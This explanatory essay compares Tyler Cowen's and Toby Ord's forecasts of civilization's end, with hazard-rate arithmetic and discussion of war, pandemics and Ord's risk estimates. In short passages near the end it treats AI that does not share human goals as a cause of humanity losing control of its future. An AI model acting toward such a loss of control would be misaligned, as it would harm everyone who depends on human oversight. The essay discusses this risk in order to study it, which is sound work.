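# Tyler Cowen and Toby Ord on whether civilization can become lastingly safe

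## What it would mean for civilization to be lastingly safe

Tyler Cowen and Toby Ord disagree about how long human civilization can last. Cowen, an American economist, expects it to end within some centuries or millennia, most likely through war as weapons grow ever cheaper. Ord, a moral philosopher who was at Oxford when he wrote his main book on the subject, thinks humanity is in an unusually dangerous period but could reach a condition where the danger is small and stays small. He thinks that surviving the next few centuries may make it possible for civilization to last millions of years, while Cowen thinks it would probably extend civilization's life only modestly.

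Cowen teaches at George Mason University and set out his moral outlook in *Stubborn Attachments*, which Stripe Press published in October 2018. The book argues that societies should seek the highest rate of economic growth they can sustain, and says much less about how civilization might end. A few weeks before it came out, Cowen told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers, that early drafts had contained far more about existential risk (*Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments*, Conversations with Tyler, 2018). He said he had spent years cutting this material because other writers had begun to cover it, and that he had never repudiated the ideas. His forecasts therefore come largely from interviews and talks.

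Ord makes his case in *The Precipice* (2020) and several later papers. Cowen had stated most of his view about eighteen months before that book appeared, and neither man seems to have answered the other's forecast by name. The closest either comes is a footnote in Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that points readers to progress studies, a field that Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison proposed in a 2019 essay. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) addresses a question very important to Cowen's book, whether faster progress is still good if it also brings humanity's end nearer, but does not mention Cowen.

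### What counts as the end

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. Extinction would qualify, as would a collapse from which people could never recover or a dystopia they could never escape. The loss must be permanent, so a nuclear war that killed billions and sent the survivors back to subsistence farming for a thousand years would not qualify if their descendants eventually rebuilt civilization.

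Cowen usually has a different event in mind. When Wiblin asked him about the next thousand years, he said he meant a return to "some earlier, much poorer stage", perhaps with violent bands roaming the earth, rather than the death of every human being. Only some of these collapses would be permanent, so his "end" includes disasters that Ord would leave out. Ord's category also includes lasting tyranny, which Cowen's does not obviously include, since such a tyranny might be rich and orderly. Any comparison of their numbers has to adjust for these differences, and the size of the adjustment depends on how likely survivors are to recover, which nobody knows well.

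Ord hopes humanity can reach what he calls existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low, so that the total risk over all future time is small. He thinks this requires people to get out of immediate danger and to build safeguards, in institutions and in habits of prudence, that will keep working against dangers nobody has yet thought of. He considers zero risk impossible and instead thinks of a fixed budget of risk for the whole of the future, which each generation uses a little of and cannot refill.

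### The time of perils

The idea that the present danger might be a passing phase is older than Ord's book. It is usually called the "time of perils", a name that comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined a sequence of events that might occur on many planets. Life evolves, intelligence follows, and then a species discovers science and quickly acquires the power to wreck its world. Some civilizations limit what their members may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish.

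Sagan supported placing humanity inside that passage by listing technologies with the dates on which people understood their dangers. Chemists invented CFCs, the refrigerant gases, in the 1920s and 1930s, but researchers discovered only in 1974 that the gases attack the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but scientists did not grasp until 1983 what a large nuclear war would do to the whole planet. Sagan inferred that other dangers, some perhaps worse, remained undiscovered. His list supports the claim that the present is dangerous, but if new inventions keep bringing new dangers, it gives no reason to expect the danger to pass. Sagan's hope rested on restraint and on settling other worlds, so that no single disaster could reach everyone.

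He also considered a general objection to treating the present as special. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had argued that people should assume they live at an ordinary moment, somewhere in the middle of their species' history. As Sagan reports the calculation, it gives humanity at least 12 more years and at most 8 million, each bound with 97.5 percent confidence. Sagan replied that the assumption fails when there is specific evidence against it. No earlier generation could have destroyed the species or left the planet, so the range of possible outcomes is now wider in both directions.

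In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) turned Sagan's picture into a precise hypothesis: the next few centuries are very dangerous, but if people get through them, every later century will be much safer. Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks the hypothesis is probably false, while Ord accepts something close to it. Ord calls the period the Precipice and dates its start to the first atomic explosion in 1945. He also uses Sagan's phrase, and Rowe (2024) quotes "our time of perils" from the opening pages of Ord's book in a review.

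### Hazard rates and the long run

The hazard rate and cumulative risk are easy to confuse. The hazard rate is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year or century, provided it has not happened before. Cumulative risk is the chance that it happens at least once over a whole period. A small hazard rate produces a large cumulative risk if the period is long enough.

If the hazard rate is a constant *h* per year, civilization's chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. For small *h* this is very nearly e^(−*ht*), and the expected remaining time, which is the area under that curve, is 1/*h* years. However small a constant risk is, the chance of survival approaches zero over time, so catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. At one chance in a million per year, civilization could expect to last another million years, but its chance of lasting ten million would be about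 1 in 22,000.

The formula can also convert an expected lifetime into a yearly hazard. Cowen once suggested, half in jest, that civilization had 700 or 800 years left. An expected 700 years means a hazard of 1/700, or 0.14 percent, per year. Over a century, the risk is 1 − e^(−1/7), about 13 percent. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, about 17 percent. If that rate never changed, the expected remaining time would be roughly 550 years. On these figures, Cowen, supposedly the pessimist, implies a slightly lower risk for this century than Ord does.

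The match is only limited evidence of agreement, because the two numbers refer to different events and the conversion assumes a constant rate. Cowen's worry that weapons are getting cheaper suggests a rising rate, which would put less of the danger in this century. He has also given forecasts much less pessimistic than 700 years. The arithmetic does show that two people can agree closely about the next hundred years and still disagree almost completely about the next ten thousand. The table gives the chance of surviving to each date under three assumptions. The last, that the risk drops to one in a thousand per century, is only an illustration.

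| Risk of catastrophe | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, with 700 years expected | 87% | 24% | about 1 in 1.6 million |
| Constant, at one in six per century | 83% | 16% | about 1 in 83 million |
| One in six this century, one in a thousand per century afterwards | 83% | 83% | 75% |

Even the bottom row does not amount to existential security. A steady risk of one in a thousand per century gives an expected future of 100,000 years. By Ord's figures, that is a third of the time our species has already existed.

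Even a risk that keeps falling can leave no chance of surviving forever if it falls too slowly. Suppose the risk is one in six this century, one in seven in the next, one in eight in the century after, and so on without end. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is then 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 and so on, which simplifies to 5/(5 + *n*). That is one in three after ten centuries and under 5 percent after a hundred, and it approaches zero as the centuries continue. In general, the chance of surviving forever is e raised to minus the sum of all future hazard (added up continuously), so it stays above zero only if the hazard falls fast enough for that sum to be finite.

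The one other way to meet Ord's definition is to hold risk constant at a level so low that it adds up to little over the time available. That time is presumably limited, since civilization will eventually reach some physical limit such as the death of the last stars. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year, kept up for a trillion years, adds up to about 1 percent. It is hard even to picture human institutions keeping risk that low, which is presumably why a risk that keeps shrinking looks like the more natural goal.

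Believers in the time of perils need the dangerous period to be short and the risk after it to be low. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity has a 58 percent chance of getting through three such centuries, a 16 percent chance of getting through ten, and less than a half percent chance of getting through thirty.

The shape of the curve also determines how much a safer century is worth. Thorstad shows this with a simple model that he takes from Ord and from Thomas Adamczewski, who wrote up an early version of it. The model gives every century of human life the same value and assumes a constant risk per century, *r*. The expected value of the whole future is then (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries' worth, which is four centuries at a risk of 20 percent and 999 at 0.1 percent. Eliminating all the risk in the present century alone would add exactly one century's worth, whatever *r* is, because later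 centuries would be as dangerous as before. If the danger does pass, eliminating this century's risk also improves the chance of reaching the long safe period that follows, and may be worth vastly more. Much of the practical importance of Ord's project therefore depends on whether the danger will pass, which Cowen doubts.

### What Cowen and Ord both believe

None of this would matter much to someone who cared only about the next generation or two. Cowen and Ord both reject that attitude because they reject pure time preference, which means counting a person's well-being for less merely because it comes later. Economists often give less weight to later benefits for other reasons, many of them sound. People may be richer later and need an extra dollar less, or the benefit may never arrive. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), Ord reports that philosophers almost uniformly set the rate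 of pure time preference at zero, as he does, while the default in economics is higher, perhaps 1 percent a year.

One percent sounds harmless. Ord points out that it makes a stream of damage that begins in 500 years and continues for a billion years less bad than a single year of the same damage today. (The delay shrinks each year of damage to e^(−5), about 0.7 percent of its weight, and the billion years after that count for only about a hundred.)

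Cowen, an economist, came to the same position much earlier. He and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued for it in *Against the social discount rate* (Cowen and Parfit, 1992). He still held it in 2018, when he accepted discount rates for a firm's cash flow but not for human well-being on Conversations with Tyler. He imagined astronauts who travel near the speed of light and come home in the distant future, though little time has passed for them. He said it would be absurd to take less care of their lives because their ship was faster.

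A hazard rate differs from pure time preference, though both enter the calculation in the same form. Someone who expects civilization to last 700 years has reason to multiply a benefit *t* years away by e^(−*t*/700), the chance that anyone will be there to enjoy it. A benefit 700 years away would keep 37 percent of its value, whereas a pure time preference of 1 percent a year would leave less than a tenth of one percent. So even on his most pessimistic figure, Cowen has to give the distant future far more weight than a conventional economist would. Ord prefers to model the chance of extinction separately from the discount rate, since the hazard may vary over time and people may be able to change it. Including it in a fixed rate would rule out those changes, which are what he wants to study.

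Both men also think the end of civilization would be terrible, and not only for those alive to see it. In his book, Cowen calls the end of the world "a terrible event" even if it comes in the very distant future, and says that a world with civilization 300 years from now is much better than one without. He told Wiblin that he endorses most of what the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, has written on existential risk. Ord gives several reasons why the end of civilization would be terrible: the loss of future lives, the harm to people now living, a debt owed to earlier generations, and the possibility that humans are the only rational beings in the universe.

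Not all philosophers accept this. Theron Pummer, reviewing *The Precipice* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2020, noted that on some views it is bad to create miserable lives but not good to create happy ones, and that people who hold such a view might regard a peaceful extinction as no loss. Cowen does not share that view. When Wiblin asked whether he would simply add up the consequences for everyone, including future people, Cowen said yes, as long as rights were respected.

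## Why Cowen expects civilization to end

Cowen thinks a ruinous war is unlikely in any given year but almost certain over a long enough period. He has said several times when he expects one, but his dates are inconsistent.

### The forecasts

In September 2018, on Conversations with Tyler, Wiblin asked Cowen how likely it was that neither humans nor any successor species would exist in 100, 1,000 or 10,000 years. For 100 years, Cowen called the chance extremely small, roughly that of a cosmic accident. For 1,000 years, he said at least 10 percent, but for a collapse rather than extinction. He gave no probability for 10,000 years, though he later supposed, for the sake of argument, that everything would most likely end in 10,000 years.

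A much shorter figure comes from a talk at Stanford. Ben Eisenpress, commenting on Max_Daniel's *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (2021), quoted Cowen as expecting advanced civilization to last something like another 600 or 700 years. When Dwarkesh Patel asked about the talk on his podcast, in *Tyler Cowen – The Great Reset* (2020), Cowen recalled saying 700 or 800 years, off the top of his head and only half seriously. He barely remembered the remark but had recognized it when someone repeated it on Twitter. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Tyler Cowen* (2021), he gave 700 or 800 years as the most that civilization could expect, "and that's being generous". He seems to have kept repeating one offhand guess. In a talk at the University of St Andrews in December 2022, he said only that the world as we know it probably has less than 1,000 years left.

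The table converts these remarks into risks, on the assumption that the yearly hazard never changes.

| Forecast | Risk per century | Risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% in 1,000 years (2018) | at least 1% | at least 10% |
| An end in 10,000 years (2018, as a supposition) | 1% | 10% |
| 600 or 700 years (Stanford talk) | 13% to 15% | 76% to 81% |
| 700 or 800 years (2020 and 2021) | 12% to 13% | 71% to 76% |
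| Probably under 1,000 years (December 2022) | at least 7% | over 50% |

The 2018 figures and the 700-year figures differ by more than a factor of ten. A 76 percent risk is technically "at least 10 percent", but that would be an odd way to describe it. The figures conflict less if the yearly risk rises over time. If it started at zero and rose by the same amount each year, an expected survival time of 700 years would imply a risk of under 2 percent this century, which fits Cowen's calm about the near future. The risk over 1,000 years would still be about 80 percent.

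In 2018 Cowen also put the chance that two countries each fire one nuclear weapon at the other within 30 years at "easily, say, 5 percent". At that rate, the expected wait for such an exchange is about 585 years, close to the Stanford figure. But he thought life might go on much as before for most of the world afterward. Civilization would therefore end in 700 years only if nearly every exchange escalated or the danger grew.

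When Patel pressed him in *Tyler Cowen – Talent, Collapse, & Pessimism of Sex* (2022), Cowen came close to predicting a permanent collapse, the only kind Ord would count. He expected medieval living standards, a tiny population and a great deal of violence. He thought it "crazy wrong" to assume that survivors would recover in 400 years, though he would not say they never would. He pointed out that humans made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years, and that few of the world's many fairly independent regions around 1500 made much progress.

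The first of these facts is weak evidence, because early humans had no crops, livestock or writing, whereas survivors of a modern war would probably keep some of each. The regions of 1500 are a better comparison, but once Britain had industrialized, others could copy it, so nobody can tell how many would have industrialized on their own. If survivors had an even chance of recovering, a 13 percent risk of collapse per century would mean about a 7 percent risk of existential catastrophe per century, well below Ord's estimate of one in six for the next hundred years.

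### Cheap weapons

Cowen told Fridman that cooperation usually pays, even between enemies, and that people mostly do cooperate. His pessimism comes from an idea in game theory, the "trembling hand": players who understand their own interests still occasionally do something crazy. He had in mind a reckless general, a false alarm about incoming missiles, or another Hitler who does not much care about his own destruction. He likened war to a Poisson process, in which events occur at random at a constant average rate.

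Fridman replied that people may get better at avoiding trouble as it gets closer, just as students work harder before an exam. This is a serious objection, because such improvement would make the risk fall over time. Cowen answered that cooperation has to hold every time, so one outlier is enough to break it.

Patel offered a different reason for hope from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that open societies innovate faster than their enemies and so should find defences before anyone finds a way to destroy them. Cowen answered that destroying things takes far fewer resources than building them. He also doubted that the danger would come from a rival power with better bombs. A mistake or a mad leader on one's own side would be enough to cause disaster, and out-innovating the enemy would not prevent that.

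The last step in Cowen's argument is that weapons keep getting cheaper. In Conversations with Tyler's *Steven Pinker on Language, Reason, and the Future of Violence* (2016), Cowen asked the psychologist Steven Pinker to imagine that anyone on earth could destroy much of a major city for $10,000 and a few months' work, and asked how long it would be before somebody did it. Pinker guessed "maybe not too long". Cowen then argued that the price of destructive power has fallen for as long as economies have grown, and that if growth continues, the world will approach something like his example, suffer a few such attacks and slide into serious disorder. He does not think this requires a new invention. Nuclear weapons might get cheaper, or biological weapons easier to carry and use, and he even worries that better batteries would let people carry more destructive energy.

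If *n* people or groups hold a weapon and each has a chance *p* of using it in a given year, the expected number of attacks that year is *np*. Nine governments have nuclear weapons today. If all eight billion people could destroy a city, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given year, the expected number of destroyed cities would be eight a year.

Pinker replied that not all technologies improve indefinitely. Airliners have flown at about the same speed since the late 1950s, and making a nuclear weapon still seems to take thousands of centrifuges. He also thought that terrorism is limited by the number of people who want to commit it, since almost anyone can already make a pressure-cooker bomb. Cowen later told Patel that he had become more confident because Pinker had no decent answer, which seems unfair to Pinker.

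The second reply is better, and Cowen has partly accepted it. In 2018 he noted that the wave of attacks many people expected after September 11 never came, although a few men with guns could have carried them out. He said that thinking about why so few people are competent, motivated and organized enough to do so made him "a little more optimistic". Still, when billions of people might hold a weapon, even an extremely rare motive to use it matters, as the arithmetic shows. I would press him on how a few attacks that destroyed cities would bring down the rest of civilization, which he has never explained in any detail.

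### The ways out

Cowen doubts that any of the usual remedies would work, even though the destruction of a few cities would give governments an overwhelming motive to prevent more. When Wiblin suggested a world government in 2018, Cowen replied that the European Union can barely hold together countries with much in common, and that the nations of Southeast Asia could never agree to such a close union. Forcing a union on the world would cause the conflict it was meant to prevent.

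Surveillance might catch attackers early, and Cowen allowed that it may have stopped some follow-up attacks after September 11. But he thinks it corrupts rulers and makes power more worth seizing, so a country could have calmer streets but a higher risk of coups. He expects little from regulation either. He predicted that parents seeking genetic engineering would go abroad or to black markets, and that the laxest country would set the standard. He also considered halting technology altogether. Even if we knew that the world would survive only as a society of hobbits, he argued, getting there would take brutal totalitarians, who might bring on the nuclear war sooner.

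Settling other planets would spread the risk, and Cowen would vote to fund it, but he does not expect it to happen on a useful scale. Distances are vast, travel is hard on the body, and he sees no economic reason to leave while oceans and deserts are empty. He told Patel that he would go to Mars "once they fill up Nevada". His reply addresses the claim that people will need more room, but not the claim that they need a refuge. In 2018 he conceded that the moon and Mars are big enough to provide one.

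Cowen is more hopeful about ordinary diplomacy. Governments worked together to secure loose nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union fell apart, and the weapons have spread more slowly than many people predicted. He wants better warning systems and safer arsenals. In a 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, the journalist Annie Jacobsen called nuclear deterrence madness, and he treated the problem as finding the least harmful form of madness. He also told Wiblin that institutions are improving faster than technology, because most of the world's recent growth came from better management and incentives, with perhaps one percentage point coming from new inventions. Those improvements may not help much here, because better-run companies don't stop generals from starting a war.

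Most of these objections concern current politics, while the forecast covers centuries. Political institutions can change greatly within a lifetime, and many living Europeans were born before the European Union existed. A small yearly chance of a lasting remedy also adds up over time, just as a small yearly chance of disaster does. If disaster and a permanent solution each arrive at an average rate of one per 700 years, they are equally likely to come first. Cowen's conclusion therefore requires that lasting solutions be much less likely than disasters, or that no solution be truly permanent.

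### Is war in decline?

Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence, including war, has declined over the long run. Cowen accepts that the yearly chance of a very violent war has fallen, but told Patel that the same data fit a "ratchet", in which major wars come less often and each is worse than the last.

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether wars between states had become less frequent or smaller, using 95 wars from 1823 to 2003. He found that the relative calm since 1945 could easily be luck, because similar quiet periods occur even when the underlying risk of war stays constant. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statistics could confirm a real decline. He found no clear trend in the size of wars either, so his results do not support the ratchet.

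They do support Cowen's fear of rare, enormous wars. In Clauset's model, a war ten times as deadly is only three or four times as rare. He extended this pattern far beyond any recorded war and estimated a median wait of about 1,300 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, with a plausible range of about 400 to more than 11,000 years. The median corresponds to a risk of about 5 percent per century, which is between Cowen's two sets of forecasts. But no war has had even a fiftieth as many battle deaths, and the range is wide enough to include almost all of Cowen's forecasts.

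The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Only the Dead* (2019). He measured how often states used force against one another, adjusting for the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight, and how far their conflicts escalated. He found no steady fall in the rate of conflict over the two centuries after Napoleon, only a drop after the Cold War. He also found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate.

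Neither result shows that the danger is constant. Great wars are so rare that a real decline since 1945 would be very hard to detect, and nuclear weapons may have changed leaders' behaviour in ways that cannot be inferred from nineteenth-century wars. Pinker became somewhat less confident after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, saying he had underestimated the appeal of conquest. In Conversations with Tyler's *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment* (2025), Cowen predicted a steady rise in sabotage, cyberattacks and other low-level conflict between major powers, stopping short of nuclear war. Pinker answered that the conflict in Ukraine might have started a world war a century ago, and that such a war is less likely now.

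### How long civilizations last

In *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen writes that the average civilization lasted only 400 years and that the number seems to be falling. Both claims probably come from a count that the science writer Michael Shermer published in *Scientific American* in 2002. Shermer found an average lifespan of about 420 years for the 60 civilizations he listed, and about 305 years for the 28 that arose after the fall of Rome.

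Shermer's list is a poor guide to the end of civilization. He counted Chinese dynasties separately, though Chinese civilization outlived each of them. He also included modern states that still exist and counted their years only up to the present. He could not have credited a country founded in 1776 with more than 226 years, however long it eventually lasts, so at least part of the apparent decline comes from how he counted.

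Later researchers asked the better question of how the risk changes with age. Samuel Arbesman examined 41 ancient empires in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) and found that they lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifetimes fit a constant risk of collapse, so an old empire was no more likely to fall in the next year than a young one. Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied hundreds of premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) and found that the risk rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off.

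Cowen's assumption of a constant risk resembles Arbesman's pattern, but these studies measure how long individual states lasted. Rival states conquered or absorbed many of them, and farming, trade and writing usually carried on under new rulers. A global civilization has no outside conqueror, but it also has no unaffected neighbour to help it recover, and a failure in one region can spread to the rest. The record of past states gives little idea which difference matters more. Cowen's figure of 700 years is longer than the average in any of these lists, so he is not simply assuming that global civilization will last as long as a typical past state.

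### The silence of the sky

Cowen also sees support for his view in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of alien civilizations in a universe with so many planets. He suggested to Pinker in 2016 that this would be unsurprising if civilizations tend to destroy themselves once energy becomes cheap. Pinker saw no reason why intelligence should always evolve with humanlike aggression, and thought advanced societies might instead learn to make war obsolete.

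Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord challenged the puzzle itself in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). The usual approach multiplies a best guess for each condition that a civilization requires, such as a suitable planet and the origin of life. They used a simple example to show how this misleads, with nine conditions and a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If each condition has a one-in-ten chance, the expected number of civilizations is 100, and an empty galaxy is practically impossible. If each chance could instead be anything from zero to one in five, the expected number is still 100, but the galaxy is empty more than a fifth of the time, because a few very low values are enough to make the product tiny.

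Using ranges that reflect scientific uncertainty, they put the chance that humans are alone in the galaxy at 53 to 99.6 percent, and in the observable universe at 39 to 85 percent. When Wiblin raised this work in 2018, Cowen agreed that the paradox was weaker than people used to think but said the silence should still make one somewhat more pessimistic. He is right that the silence is some evidence for pessimism. But most of the uncertainty is about how easily life begins, so the silence should mainly lower our estimate of that, and only slightly lower our estimate of how long civilizations last.

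His own views further weaken the inference. If interstellar travel is as impractical as he believes, long-lived civilizations would mostly stay at home, so the absence of visitors would be weak evidence about whether they survive. The kind of collapse he usually describes also would not explain a permanent silence unless survivors almost never recovered.

### Artificial intelligence

AI plays little part in these forecasts. At St Andrews in 2022, Cowen ranked war, nuclear or otherwise, as a larger danger than artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. He also doubted that safety research would help if he was wrong. He argued that if a sufficiently powerful AI can destroy everything, the outcome depends on the least safe system, so making 97 percent of systems safe is not enough. He told Patel the same year that more careless developers would arrive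 ten years later.

Cowen thought no authority could stop AI worldwide, so he said the practical question was whether the United States or China would develop it first, and he wanted it to be the United States. This fits badly with his argument about careless developers, because developing AI first does not stop a reckless rival from doing so ten years later unless the leader can control what everyone else builds. Cowen does not think that kind of control is possible.

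In a March 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, Cowen argued that AI had made the future radically unpredictable. He saw doom as one distant possibility among many and thought confident forecasts of it should be met with agnosticism. In April 2025 he judged that OpenAI's o3 model already amounted to artificial general intelligence, and when he spoke to Pinker that September, his worry was still conflict between major powers. He gave no new date for the end of civilization in any of these statements. But if nobody can foresee where AI will lead, his estimate of 700 years also deserves less confidence, and it could be either too long or too short.

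## Why Ord thinks the danger can be brought down for good

Ord agrees with Cowen that civilization could not last long at the present level of risk. He is more hopeful because he thinks people can lower it. He estimates that very little of the danger comes from nature, and people who create a danger can in principle stop creating it.

### The estimates

Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards had carried a 1 percent risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in 500 million. Ord puts the natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which gives an 82 percent chance of surviving that long. On Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021), he said that survivorship bias does not fully explain humanity's record. Species typically last about a million years, which is consistent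 with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century.

The long record provides no evidence about dangers that people have only recently created. Ord estimates those using his own judgement, and he considers the estimates accurate only to the right order of magnitude. The table shows his 2020 estimates and the changes he described in February 2024.

| Source of risk | Next 100 years (2020) | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
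| AI that does not share human goals | 1 in 10 | mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | down |
| All sources, including some not listed | 1 in 6 | no new figure |

In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord declined to update the numbers because they were heavily rounded and none had moved far. The worst climate outcomes had become less likely, partly because emissions were well below the most extreme path and partly because scientists had narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. He also expected arsenals to grow, since the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be extended again.

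Cowen puts war first among the dangers, while Ord estimates that AI is a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Much of the difference arises because Ord counts a catastrophe as existential only if the loss is permanent. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), he argued that survivors would probably rebuild, because civilization arose independently about five times and Europe did not collapse when the Black Death killed at least a quarter of its people. This is a fair reply to Cowen's doubts about recovery, although industry, unlike farming and cities, arose independently only once.

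Ord already assumes that people will respond to the danger when he puts the risk at one in six. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), he said the risk would be about one in three if the world went on mostly ignoring it. He expects near misses and visibly powerful technology to frighten people into removing about half of that risk. He thinks that with a really good effort, humanity could have a 99 percent chance of getting through the century.

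Other forecasters see much less risk than Ord does, and nobody has data that could settle a disagreement this large. MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) cites a 4 percent chance of extinction this century from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1 percent from a survey of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Those figures leave out permanent collapse and dystopia, which Ord includes. The researcher Michael Aird's 2020 database of such estimates includes those of James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book. Fodor put the risk from AI at 0.05 percent over a century, a two-hundredth of Ord's figure, but warned readers not to take his number very seriously.

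According to Aird, Ord gives humanity about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and achieving something close to the best future open to it. If the chance of getting through the next hundred years is five in six, the chance of success after that must be about 60 percent. On these figures, failure is about twice as likely after the next hundred years as during them, though some of those later failures might be safe but disappointing futures.

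### How a falling risk adds up

At a steady risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only a twentieth of the time it has already survived. In *The Precipice*, Ord compares this with a risk that starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent, and so on. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is then

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.9046,

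or about 90.46 percent, however many centuries pass.

The product stays above zero because the risks fall fast enough to have a finite sum, 0.01/(1 − 0.9), or 10 percent. The chance of at least one disaster is at most that sum, so the chance of survival is at least 90 percent. The actual chance of survival is slightly higher because the sum overcounts cases in which several disasters would have struck.

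Ord's example begins after people have already brought the risk down to 1 percent. The result is much less comforting if the example starts from his own estimate for this century, which is one in six. The next table starts from that estimate and assumes the risk falls by the same percentage every century.

| Fall in risk each century | Chance of never suffering a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17% |
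| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% |

If the risk fell by a tenth each century, it would take almost 27 centuries to reach 1 percent, and humanity would probably not survive that long. A quick early drop matters much more than a steady decline later. If the risk were one in six this century and then followed Ord's example from the next century, the chance of lasting survival would be about 75 percent.

His example also requires the total risk to fall below today's natural risk after about 44 centuries, so people would eventually need defences against supervolcanoes and large asteroids as well as against one another.

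### Where the fall would come from

Ord thinks a constant amount of effort could keep lowering the risk, because some safeguards keep working for a very long time. Knowledge about a danger helps every later generation, and so does an institution that watches for new dangers, provided it lasts. If instead each century's dangers were unrelated to the last century's, people would have to work harder and harder to keep the risk falling.

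The search for dangerous asteroids is a good example. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and proposed in 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers have since found about 95 percent of the nearby asteroids between one and ten kilometres wide and, they believe, all the larger ones. Ord told Clearer Thinking that the chance of one of the larger asteroids hitting Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million, compared with 1 in a million in an ordinary century. But the search was cheap enough for one country to lead, and no rival stood to lose from it. It also showed that people were safe but gave them no way to stop a large asteroid. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that none of the known deflection methods would work on one big enough to threaten extinction.

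Engineered diseases are a harder case, and Ord accepts an argument much like Cowen's about cheap weapons. He told the Future of Life Institute that university students were repeating major breakthroughs in genetic engineering within two years. He fears that as millions of people gain such skills, one of them may be like the members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and wanted to kill everyone.

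In his 2024 talk, Ord described defences that might keep up. Laboratories could sequence the genetic material in waste water and look for any unfamiliar sequence that is growing exponentially, perhaps before anyone has symptoms. Better filters and germicidal ultraviolet light could clean the air in offices and schools. These measures would work against many pathogens, including new ones, require little effort from the public, and be hard to turn into weapons. They are the best specific answer to Cowen's point that destruction is easier than construction, because the same filter can protect people from many attacks as well as ordinary flu. The obstacle is political. Many biosecurity experts had expected governments to overspend on biological defence after Covid and then lose interest, but by Ord's account Britain spent disappointingly little and the United States did even worse.

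Ord also suggests that the number of new dangers may be limited, because technology might reach a ceiling, after which there would be no new inventions to worry about. But he told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw no particular sign that people were running out of threats to discover. A ceiling would also leave existing weapons in place, so if anyone could make a plague cheaply when progress stopped, the danger would continue.

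He therefore relies heavily on people becoming more prudent. He compares humanity to an adolescent who is strong enough to get into serious trouble but too impatient to think about the rest of their life. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he proposed official representatives for future generations, perhaps with seats in the United States Senate or the House of Lords. He is encouraged by the rise of environmentalism, which was hardly part of ordinary morality in the 1950s. Within about ten years of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, most English-speaking countries had environment ministers. Yet governments have often neglected even existing institutions. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had four employees when Ord's book came out.

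### State risks and transition risks

Ord distinguishes state risks, which last as long as some condition lasts, from transition risks, which people face once while passing from one condition to another. Large nuclear arsenals pose a state risk, because each further year they exist adds to the danger. The arrival of AI more intelligent than people may be a transition risk. Ord explained his estimate of the risk from AI to Wiblin and colleagues as a 50 percent chance that such AI arrives within a century, multiplied by a 20 percent chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

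The distinction helps explain how a high risk could fall quickly. If AI accounts for a risk of one in ten this century, and the other dangers are independent of it, those dangers come to about 7 percent. A civilization that survived the arrival of AI would face only that 7 percent in the next century, even if it made no other progress. This is less than half the original risk, but at that rate civilization would still last only about 13 centuries on average, so passing one transition is not enough for existential security.

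People should leave a dangerous state as fast as they can, but take their time over a dangerous transition. If advanced AI would end every other danger when it went well, then on Ord's figures, waiting ten more years for it would add about 0.8 percentage points of risk from those other dangers. The delay would still be worth it if it reduced the danger of the transition from 20 percent to below about 19.4 percent.

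### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad thinks this is too much to hope for. A risk of 20 percent per century would have to fall two-hundredfold, to 0.1 percent, within a few centuries, because civilization would probably not last longer at the higher risk. He also points out that people like Ord think risk is high because technology has become so powerful. Future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise unless people get much better at managing it.

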